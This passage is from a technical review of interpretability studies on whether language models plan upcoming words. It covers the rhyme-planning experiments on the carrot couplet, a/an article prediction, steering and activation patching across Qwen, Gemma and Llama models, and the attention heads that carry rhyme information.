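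This is strong evidence that the state at the end of the prompt does not carry the choice of animal by itself, but weaker evidence against any early choice, because later positions could still attend to the original first sentence. The intervention would have had little effect on a model that had spread its choice over several positions, or on one that chose the animal only when it had to write it. It worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the other models, so the state may have some influence there. But high probe scores are not enough to establish Dong and colleagues' claim, and for the animals the further evidence mostly goes against it.

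### Turning activations into text

A probe's output is limited to the answers its designer supplies. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) instead tried to write out the paragraph a model was about to produce. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, generate up to a million texts, and saved the activations at the breaks between paragraphs.

They decoded these activations in two ways. One method gives the same model a prompt containing only a paragraph break, inserts the saved activations there and lets the model write. It needs no training and resembles the transplants in Future Lens. The other trains a linear map from the activations to the 1,024 numbers that a separate system called SONAR uses to encode a passage. SONAR then turns those numbers back into text.

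Pochinkov and colleagues measured how similar the decoded text was to the paragraph the model had written. The blank prompt alone scored 0.20, inserting the activations raised this to 0.43, and the linear map reached 0.55. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph, with no other context, gave 0.50. With the full context, the model scored 0.82. The linear map conveyed the general subject well, with 76% of its paragraphs at least in a related field, compared with 43% for the inserted activations. But only 3% of its paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15% for the inserted activations.

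This pattern suggests that much of what the linear map recovers is the subject of the document. The prompts for the texts gave a title and a few topics, so a decoder that recovered only these could roughly predict the next paragraph's topic. The study's baselines do not separate information about the whole document from information specific to the next paragraph. Comparing the decoder with one that used only the title, or activations from an earlier paragraph break, would show how much of the score depends on information specific to the next paragraph.

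In a second experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues tested when information about the next paragraph appears. They had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on different topics and decoded the activations token by token around the break. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to turn to the second topic when it is due rather than prepare the second paragraph while writing the first. This result fits awkwardly with their definition of planning, which counts a model as planning a paragraph if someone can decode the content beforehand. A model that has just looked up its next topic would meet that definition without having planned anything.

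Methods that produce text need stricter checks than probes that choose from a list, because a fluent decoder can fill gaps with plausible guesses. If a decoder wrote "rabbit" when given the activations at the line break in the carrot couplet, it might have read the model's choice, or it might have read "carrot" and guessed "rabbit" from that. A researcher could test this with several first lines that would make the decoder equally likely to guess "rabbit", but for which the model ends the couplet with different words. If the decoder wrote "rabbit" for all of them, it would not be reading the model's choice.

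### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid training a probe on the answer. They trained a separate network to compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, without telling it which later words to look for. They then counted how often each code for the states before the output occurred with each code for the states that followed. From these counts they calculated *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

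I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Suppose the line break has two equally common codes and the ending also has two. If each line-break code always occurs with its own ending code, the mutual information is 1 bit. If this pairing holds only three times out of four, the mutual information falls to about 0.19 bits, and if the codes are unrelated, it is zero.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied this to an artificial grammar, path-finding problems and ordinary text. The states before the output kept information about tokens well beyond the next one when a problem required looking further ahead, but mostly about nearby tokens when nearby syntax largely determined the next one. Training models to predict several tokens at once only slightly extended how far ahead this information reached, a smaller effect than the path-star results might suggest.

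They also looked for signs that models consider more than one possible answer. When a problem had several correct continuations, the internal states contained information about correct ones that the model did not write. The amount of information varied with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model. This information could be present because the model was comparing alternatives, or because it had only worked out which continuations were allowed. In the couplet, a state from which both "rabbit" and "habit" can be decoded could represent two candidate endings or just their shared sound.

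Mutual information avoids the problem of a probe that learns the answers, but the prompt can still influence the result. Two sets of states can share information because both depend on the word "carrot", even if neither affects the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only to compare conditions within the same experiment, because its absolute value depends on the number of codes. They do not treat it as a direct measure of planning. Their method also averages over many texts, so it cannot show whether a model planned a particular line.

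### What follows from success or failure

If a probe beats a good text classifier on new prompts and fails on a control task, a researcher can conclude that the chosen position and layer contain readable information about the later word. This information may be enough to predict what a model will write, and it gives the researcher a place to intervene. But Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which probes recovered information that models did not use for their task. Even if a model does use the information, it may use it only at the last word.

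A failed probe supports an even narrower conclusion, because the information may be in another layer, spread over several tokens, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Pochinkov and colleagues had this difficulty when they tried to decode an outline of a whole document from the activations just after the prompt. They recovered the general subject in about half of cases but few details. They concluded that the model either does not plan at that scale or does not represent its plan linearly. They thought the first more likely because their token-by-token experiment had found so little preparation before the paragraph break, but that experiment used a different, larger model, so it supports their conclusion only indirectly.

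A probe's failure to find a plan is more informative if the researcher checks that the probe would have found one had it been there. In the couplet, she could train the same kind of probe, with the same amount of data, to read the last word from the token just before it. If the probe fails there too, its failure at the line break is weak evidence against a plan. If it succeeds there but cannot beat a text classifier at the line break, she has some reason to think that the model had not yet settled on a word when the line began. The model could still settle on one a few words later, so she would have to repeat the test at each position in the line.

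## Tracing how a planned word shapes the words before it

A probe that detects "rabbit" at the line break cannot show whether the model wrote "starving" because it planned to write "rabbit". To find out, a researcher has to identify the state that represents the planned word, trace its effects on the words in between, and change that state. *Circuit tracing* does this by breaking a model's computation on one prompt into features and mapping how they affect one another.

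### Replacing a layer with features

The small local network in each layer of a transformer is called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Its neurons are hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *transcoder* is a separate network that researchers train to imitate the MLP using parts that are easier to understand. Hanna and Ameisen use one for each layer. If h is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

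z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation, the encoder, turns the input into z, a list of feature activations. The function f sets negative values to zero. The second equation, the decoder, turns z into ŷ, an estimate of the MLP's output. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, the direction it adds to the hidden state when active. Training rewards accurate estimates but penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once, and many features each respond to a single concept, such as accounting. The transcoders for Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, have 163,840 features in each layer.

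Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature write to later layers as well as its own. Their *cross-layer transcoder* computes

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σₖ≤ₗ W_dec(k→l) a(k)

Here x(l) is the hidden state at layer l, a(l) lists the activations of the features that read from it, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimate for layer l is the sum of what the features in that layer and all earlier layers write there. Letting features write to later layers makes the resulting maps simpler. For example, when a model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. But this merging can also hide steps that the model takes.

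Both kinds of transcoder are imperfect copies. The largest one Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%. When they replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with their best transcoder for it, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts.

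### From features to an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* maps how the features led to one output on one prompt. Researchers build and test it in six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active. Wherever the transcoder's estimate differs from the MLP's real output, add the difference back as an *error node*. The rebuilt model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
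2. Hold fixed the attention weights and the factors that each layer uses to rescale its input. The input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from tokens, error nodes and earlier features.
3. Calculate each contribution. If a source s has activation aₛ, and w(s→t) measures how strongly its direction feeds the target t, the contribution is aₛ × w(s→t). These contributions are the edges of the graph.
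4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Label each remaining feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes, then group features with similar roles.
6. Change the activations of some features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. With a per-layer transcoder, this means replacing z with altered activations z′ and adding W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's output.

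Suppose a model has just read "Someone who handles financial records is". A feature for accountants has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say *an*" feature, which promotes the word "an", so it contributes 1.5 to that feature's activation. A feature for sentences that need an article contributes another 0.5, which brings the activation to 2. If the "say *an*" feature has a weight of 1 to the output, it adds 2 points to the score for "an". The accountant feature also adds 0.3 points to that score directly.

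Pruning has to take account of indirect influence. In this example, the "say *an*" feature supplies 87% of the score for "an", and the accountant feature supplies three-quarters of the input to "say *an*". Together with its direct share of 13%, the accountant feature has an influence of about 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.75, or 78%. For a whole graph, one puts these shares into a matrix A and adds up paths of every length:

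B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues usually remove nine-tenths of a graph's nodes and lose about a fifth of the behaviour it explains.

The graph doesn't show why the model attends to some words and not others. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to write "Sally" again. It cannot show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, since the method holds the attention weights fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to these graphs.

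Attribution graphs may also miss other parts of the computation. Error nodes influence the output but have no interpretation, and on unusual prompts they can make up most of the graph. Inactive features do not appear, even when suppressing them affected the output. Even a transcoder that accurately reproduces the MLP's outputs may compute them differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of interventions fairly well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. An attribution graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, and most of the evidence comes from the interventions.

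### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to the couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", tracing back from the last word to what had promoted it. They found important features active at the line break, before the second line began. Features at the end of "grab it", which closes the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with it, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promoted the word itself. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and for the subject combining at the end of the second line to favour "rabbit".

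Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break led the model to end its line with "a powerful habit" instead, as Nainani and colleagues recount. Lindsey and colleagues also tried to make the line end in "green", using a feature they had found in another poem. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" at one token at a time, which affected the final word only at the line break. If the "green" feature just raised the probability of "green" wherever it was active, it should have worked at least as well near the end of the line. The result suggests that later positions read the ending from the line break in particular, which makes the line break a planning site.

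These results show forward planning, but the model could still have used the features at the line break only to choose the last word, and not the words leading up to it. To check this, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break contributed to "like" through features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced the comparison with wording that led to "habit". This is the most direct evidence in the study that the planned word shaped the words before it, because the graph shows a route from "rabbit" to "like" and the intervention changes what the model writes there.

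Lindsey and colleagues then let the model rewrite the entire second line under each intervention, sampling 500 lines each time. The structure of the line changed to suit the new ending. Finally, in a random sample of 25 poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected, and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected.

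This experiment addresses the concern that "carrot" would have made "rabbit" likely even without a plan, since nothing in a line about moonlight suggests a rabbit. It provides less information about how well the words before the injected ending fit it. "Verdant" leads naturally to "green", but another successful line, "who tried to be helpful and green", could have ended in almost any adjective. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how often the new wording made the new ending more likely. The injected words also usually failed to rhyme with the first line, so the model was following a plan that it would not have formed by itself.

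They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their transcoder lacked features for some of the planned words. They say that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are a biased sample of those successes. The carrot couplet therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme and write towards it, but not how often it does so.

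### Why an accountant needs "an"

Hanna and Ameisen used grammar to test planning over shorter distances, because it constrains wording more strictly than rhyme. Their a/an task contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects, each preceded by a completed example: "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". Since 353 of the answers need "a", a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore report *recall*, which is how often the model writes each form when that form is needed. Their is/are task has 360 sentences about how many animals are left.

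All the models did well on "a" and "are", which are the more common answers. Their recall of the rarer forms rose with size:

| Qwen-3 model (billions of parameters) | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 | None: they always write "a" | Very low |
| 4 | Intermediate | Just below chance |
| 8 | Intermediate, and higher than at 4 | Perfect |
| 14 | Above 80% | Perfect |

The graph for the accountant sentence in the 14-billion-parameter model resembles the worked example above. Features for accounting are active at "is", before the model has written an article. They activate features that promote "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". The accounting features seem to be ordinary representations of the word, not features reserved for planning.

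To test the circuit on the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen selected planning features automatically. They chose features that were active at "is" and that either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most. When a model had chosen the right article, setting these features to zero lowered the probability of that article, but only if it was "an". When a model had chosen wrongly, multiplying the features' activations by five sharply raised the probability of "an" where "an" was correct. The same changes to randomly chosen active features occasionally did harm but did not help.

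The effect on cases that needed "a" was almost zero both times. A model probably writes "a" by default and uses the planned word mainly to switch to "an". A correct "a" is therefore poor evidence of planning, and most of the dataset provides little evidence about it. Multiplying the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models had far fewer active planning features when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded, so it seems they can plan the noun but don't do so reliably.

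A sceptic could explain all this without appealing to planning. The direction of the accountant feature might happen to resemble the direction that raises the score of "an". If another part of the model recognised that an article was due and raised the scores of both "a" and "an", the accountant feature would then raise "an" above "a", without any step that works out which article suits the noun.

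Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others, so only the direct effect could reach the output. In the worked example, multiplying the accountant feature by five raises the score for "an" by 7.2 points, of which 6 come through the "say *an*" feature and 1.2 directly. Freezing the other features would leave only the 1.2. In the real models, the effects were much weaker with the other features frozen, and multiplying the planning features did harm as often as good. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, as the graph suggests.

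They also activated the planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against the sceptic, because a feature that directly raised the probability of "an" should have done so in stories too. But it also shows that planning a noun does not always lead the models to write its article. The models seem to plan backwards from "accountant" only when the sentence already calls for an article.

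Outside English the results were mixed. In Spanish, where the model must choose "el" or "la" before the noun, recall of "la" never exceeded 60%. The models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English speaks of a "head" of cattle. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences with different measure words and replaced the planning features of each with those of another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. Direct effects alone produced about half as many changes, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten sentences are too few to generalise about Chinese, but they do show that the English result is not limited to "a" and "an".

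### Rhyming without writing towards the rhyme

The grammar tasks test planning only a word or two ahead. To test it over longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write the first lines of 985 couplets on 43 topics, then asked each model to write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

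The graphs showed a circuit that depends on attending to earlier text. Given the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model continued "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active. The model then attended to the end of the first line and copied features for the sound of "stayed" into the second, where they remained active until it wrote "laid".

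An attribution graph cannot confirm this explanation by itself, because the crucial step is a change in attention, so Hanna and Ameisen tested it separately. When they strengthened the features for an approaching line ending, starting early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. In couplets chosen because the model had rhymed, suppressing these features reduced the rate of rhyming from 100% to below 20%. They also identified the five attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) that attended less to the end of the first line after this suppression, and redirected only those heads away from it. The rate of rhyming fell well below 100% but remained 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features, so these heads seem to account for part of the effect.

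If the model planned its rhyme, the plan was most likely in the sound features at the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activations of these features by −3, and those of features for a different sound by 7. The two largest models they steered then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, or up to 60% if matching vowels counted as rhymes. This is a little below the models' success rate with ordinary rhymes. In these models, the steered line also diverged from the original earlier than random sampling would explain. The sound features therefore influence both the rhyme and the words before it.

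Steering could change the words before the rhyme without making them fit the new rhyme any better. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line fit the new rhyme better, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line. It did so about equally often after both.

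They also let the model finish the lines without steering. It nearly always returned to the original rhyme after the original wording, but did so in only about 60% of cases after the steered wording. This drop is weak evidence that the old wording suited the old rhyme better, because the researchers had selected couplets in which the model had already rhymed successfully from that wording, so a score of nearly 100% was close to guaranteed. And since the model still returned to the old rhyme about 60% of the time after the steered wording, that wording evidently did little to prevent it. The result fits a model that looks back for its rhyme better than one that writes towards it, though the two largest models showed a slight trend towards planning.

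A few of the larger models' couplets worked differently. Before the model wrote "in the night", for example, a feature for "night" itself was active. Hanna and Ameisen activated features like this while models continued 100 fragments of children's stories. With the "night" feature active, one continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Activating a feature for "dream" produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, remained coherent and adapted their wording to it. Those outputs often used stock phrases, so a trained habit could explain them as well as a short-range plan could.

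### Searching for plans in Gemma-2-2B

Lindsey and colleagues chose their couplet and examined it closely by hand. Nainani and colleagues wanted a procedure that could search any prompt, and built one for Gemma-2-2B. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the MLP's output from that same output instead of predicting it from the input. There are about 16,000 features in each of 26 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens offers roughly 42 million combinations of layer, feature and position. (The paper gives a tenth of this, apparently through a slip in arithmetic.) The procedure reduces the number in stages:

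1. For each token the model writes, estimate how much each feature contributed to it. Keep the smallest set that preserves at least 60% of the token's original probability, typically 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. Of these, keep the features that promote some token the model writes later. Group those at the same layer and position that promote the same later token.
3. Suppress each group and let the model write on. If the next token and at least one of those after it change, and the later token disappears, the group may carry a plan.
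4. Work backwards to find the earliest position at which suppression still has this effect.
5. Test the remaining groups just before the later token. If they affect it there but not earlier, label them as improvisation.

Using this procedure, they classified Gemma-2-2B's carrot couplet, which ends in "a crunchy habit", as improvisation. They tested the prediction of every token before "habit" and found no features that met both of their criteria for planning. But the search would have missed a plan that specified only the rhyme sound.

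The procedure found more evidence of planning in code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one task the model had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the second item in each pair, the mark. It wrote

return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])

In Python, counting starts at zero, so x[1] means the second item. Before the model wrote the comma after "marks", features promoting the later "1" were already active, the earliest of them at the word "sorted". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma. The result, sorted(marks), sorts the pairs by subject name and fails the task's tests. The researchers conclude that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1".

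This is a plausible case, because the comma is useful only if something follows it, and the digit 1 does not appear in the prompt. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because closing the bracket is bound to change the later words and remove the "1", so a single altered token is enough to meet all the remaining conditions. The earliest of these features was also in the model's first layer, where little computation has happened. It might have carried the instruction to use the second value rather than a plan for the digit, in which case suppressing it would have removed part of the model's information about the question. Replacing "1" with "0" at the same position would have been a better test, since a plan should then produce the same comma and key with only the index changed.

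Other results fell into the "can't say" class. In a task about numbers divisible by k, suppressing a feature for "for" before the model wrote "==" removed a later "for", but the prompt already contained that word. In another task, suppressing a feature for a minus sign removed the minus sign, but it also replaced the rest of the output with line after line of quotation marks. Excluding such cases is sensible, but much remains unclear, since 36 of the 60 tasks received neither the planning nor the improvisation label.

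The untuned base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks about once in 78 times. Nainani and colleagues found that the base model also plans, sometimes towards the wrong token, and suggest that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan. But the base model may have failed the planning tasks because they were harder in ways unrelated to planning.

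### Labels, strengths and costs

All these experiments depend on researchers interpreting features correctly. For addition, researchers can check an interpretation by testing a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers to see exactly when it is active. Ameisen and colleagues report making numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from example texts alone. They took one feature to mean that a sum ended in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers cannot check a feature for "rabbit" against every possible poem. They also have to group features by hand, because transcoders often split concepts into narrow pieces. No single feature was active across twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". Searching for one feature that represents the planned word could therefore miss a plan represented by several features together.

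The strength of an intervention also affects what it can show. Setting a feature to zero tests whether the model's output depended on it at its usual strength. Multiplying it by five or seven tests whether it could have an effect when much more active than usual. The a/an experiments did both, and the results agreed. The Qwen-3 couplets relied on strong steering, with multipliers that Hanna and Ameisen chose by trial and error, so the new rhymes are clearer evidence of what the sound features can do than of what they normally do. Strong steering was sometimes necessary in Claude 3.5 Haiku too. In an experiment on opposites and synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the substituted features at six times their natural strength.

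The computing time these methods need limits how many models and prompts researchers can study. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion and a larger set of features. Nainani and colleagues used about 250 hours on less powerful chips, nearly all of it to suppress groups of features and let the model continue writing. Using existing transcoders takes much less computing time, and Hanna and Ameisen say that their experiments can run in about a day on one large chip. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for making the graphs with open models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several laboratories. But there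 are few open transcoders for large models. If planning does increase with size, as the Qwen-3 results suggest, outside researchers are least able to examine the models most likely to plan.

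## Steering and patching across many models, and why the verdicts differ

Researchers can also change a model's state at the end of a first line without training a transcoder, either by steering it towards another rhyme or by patching in the state from a poem with a different rhyme. Both methods take little enough compute to use on dozens of models, but the published conclusions seem to contradict each other. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models and called planning of this kind universal from 1 billion parameters upwards. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models and found a planning site at the line break in only one.

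### The two procedures

To steer a poem from one rhyme to another, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect first lines that end in words from two *rhyme families*, such as "-ick" and "-ain". A rhyme family is a set of words that all rhyme with one another.
2. Run the model on these lines and save the hidden state at one layer and position, for example the last word of the line.
3. Average the states for each family and subtract one average from the other:

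   v = m × (mean state for "-ain" − mean state for "-ick")

4. Give the model a new first line that ends in "-ick", add v to the hidden state at the same layer and position, and let the model write the second line.

Maar and colleagues multiplied the difference vector by m = 1.5 because slightly enlarged vectors worked more consistently than unscaled ones. They changed the state at only one token.

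Patching needs only two prompts. The researcher saves one hidden state from a first line ending in "fear" and inserts it at the same layer and position in a first line ending in "fright". If the line the model writes next now tends to rhyme with "fear", the saved state carried rhyme information that the model uses.

Patching can change more of a hidden state than steering does. Suppose a state had just two numbers, one for the sound of the rhyme and one for the subject of the poem. If "-ick" lines average (1, 3) and "-ain" lines average (3, 3), the steering vector is 1.5 times the difference, or (3, 0). Adding it to a state of (1, 5) gives (4, 5), which changes the sound but keeps the subject. Patching in a state of (3, 2) from another poem changes both numbers. Patching therefore works best with two lines that differ in rhyme and little else. Steering relies on the subject cancelling out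 between the averages, which won't happen if the words in one rhyme family tend to have related meanings.

### Testing whether the wording leads to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, with 105 first lines for each written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 85 of these lines to compute the steering vectors and 20 to test them. They steered between 20 pairs of families and sampled 50 second lines for each test line, giving 1,000 couplets per pair. They tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and pair, they kept the layer and position that worked best, so their results show the effect of a well-placed change.

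Steering the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally produced a correct rhyme. The clearest exceptions were the untuned versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

A changed rhyme is evidence only of forward planning. To find out whether the words in between lead to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues used their *regeneration test*, in which the model finishes its second line again without seeing the first line or the original last word. For Gemma-2-9B's line about "enduring every trick", the test removes "trick" and the first line, "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick".

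To estimate how often the original rhyme would return by chance, Maar and colleagues counted how often the regenerated words belonged to other rhyme families. For example, if lines written to rhyme with "brick" regained an "-ick" word 20% of the time, and words from each other family appeared 2% of the time, the wording would seem to make its own rhyme ten times as likely. All 23 models scored above chance. The effect was about as strong for the new rhyme in steered lines as for the original rhyme in ordinary lines.

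However, the chance level does not account for the poem's subject. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about stars, which may well end in "light" even if the model wasn't aiming for a rhyme. Steering helps because it leaves the first line unchanged, but the steering vector could still carry a subject as well as a rhyme. Many common "-ight" words, such as "light", "night" and "bright", have related meanings. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards this rhyme family, its line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". "Golden" would fit either a plan to end on "light" or a vague push towards brightness.

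They also compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions for each token of the second line, to find where the predictions first differed. The predictions generally differed more in larger models and in those tuned to follow instructions. But among couplets that rhymed reliably, those in which steering took effect earlier did not rhyme better. Sometimes the model produced a suitable rhyme before the line had come to a natural end.

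### Two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B

To see how the rhyme reaches the second line, Maar and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B at the line break and looked for attention heads that read the change. They found two, in layers 30 and 31. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced these two heads' outputs with their outputs from the steered run.

In the poem about the house, the choice came after "enduring". The unsteered model preferred "every", which leads to "trick", and the steered model preferred "sun", which leads to "sun and rain". The table of results gives the score for "sun" minus the score for "every" as −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. The heads therefore recovered

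(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 7.21 / 8.08 ≈ 89%

of the effect. In three other couplets they recovered 59%, 93% and 66%. In the last of these, the difference rose from −4.94 to −1.07, so the model still preferred its original wording. Four selected couplets cannot show how often these heads matter, but they do show one route by which information about the rhyme can change a word before it.

The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the model's word choices only near the end of the second line. Qwen-3 retrieves its rhyme in a similar way, but Gemma-2-9B seems to do so early enough to affect its choice of a word or two that suit the rhyme.

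### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with questions. They paired nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". Near the end of a question whose answer was one noun, they steered the model towards the other. In all 23 models this shifted both the answers and the articles before them. When the question strongly suggested one noun, though, steering produced the other much less often than a question written to elicit that other noun would have. Maar and colleagues suggest that the planned answer is spread over several positions in such cases.

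A harder test was whether Gemma-3-27B chooses a verb to suit a number it has not yet written, as when answering "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering from "3" towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers to this question and "1" in 58%. The keys question was unusually favourable. Across the test questions, the same steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0%.

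The model might have written "1" only because steering had already made it write "is". Maar and colleagues checked this by adding "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". This is good evidence that steering changed the number as well as the verb, at least for some questions. Each model needs its own check, because Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3-14B and Qwen-3-32B tended to answer "1" when given a wrong "is".

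### A handoff in Gemma-3-27B

For each position, Ma and Rui asked separately whether it contains information about the coming rhyme and whether the model uses that information there. They studied models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They began by training linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it well, and better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3, the largest model had a clear gap, but models with up to 8 billion parameters did not. Ma and Rui point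 out that the line break may contain the rhyme only because it attends to the word before it, and that the model may never use this copy.

They tested this by patching, using five pairs of first lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds: "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", and "fright" and "fear". A poem about fright and a poem about fear should call for much the same words, so this choice largely prevents differences in subject from affecting the results. They sampled 20 second lines from each pair for every layer they patched.

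In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in the early layers but mostly stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and was most effective at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme (95% interval: 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because the state that controls the rhyme moves from the word to the line break.

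No other model showed a handoff. When Ma and Rui patched every layer at once, changing the state at the line break produced the new rhyme in 67% of lines from Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% from any other model. Changing the state at the last word worked in most models. It produced the new rhyme in 76% of lines from Qwen-3-32B and 75% from Llama-3.1-70B, but in only 1% from Qwen-3-0.6B. In two of the models, they also replaced the state at the last word with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather. This hardly ever produced the new rhyme, so disrupting the state does not by itself explain the effect.

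The interval around 63% is wide because the pairs gave very different results, from 40% to 90%. Sampling more lines from the same five pairs would not narrow it much. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing the margin from 15 points to 5 would take about nine times as many, or 45 pairs.

### How much the five heads explain

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked heads by how strongly the line break attended to the last word, and replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked ones with outputs from the other poem. Replacing up to three heads did almost nothing. Replacing five gave the new rhyme in 46% of lines, which is 73% of the rate from replacing the whole state (63%).

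The outputs of these heads could include information from other parts of the poem, so Ma and Rui isolated the route from the last word in two stages. They first ran the "fright" line with only its last word patched to "fear", and recorded what the five heads then wrote at the line break. They next ran the unaltered "fright" line and inserted just those recorded outputs. With their five pairs, this gave the new rhyme in 57% of lines. Hence

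0.57 / 0.63 ≈ 0.90

which is why they say that five heads recover about 90% of the model's capacity to route the rhyme through the line break.

This figure is less precise than it sounds because it compares two uncertain rates. The 57% would be only 73% of the rate for replacing the whole state if that rate were at the top of its interval, and 119% if it were at the bottom. Values above 100% are possible because replacing the whole state may also bring in information that conflicts with the poem. Five heads also happened to give the highest rate of any number tested, and with 15 the rate fell to 32%. But randomly chosen heads never produced the new rhyme, so there is little doubt that the selected ones help to carry it.

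### Small models and a corrected claim

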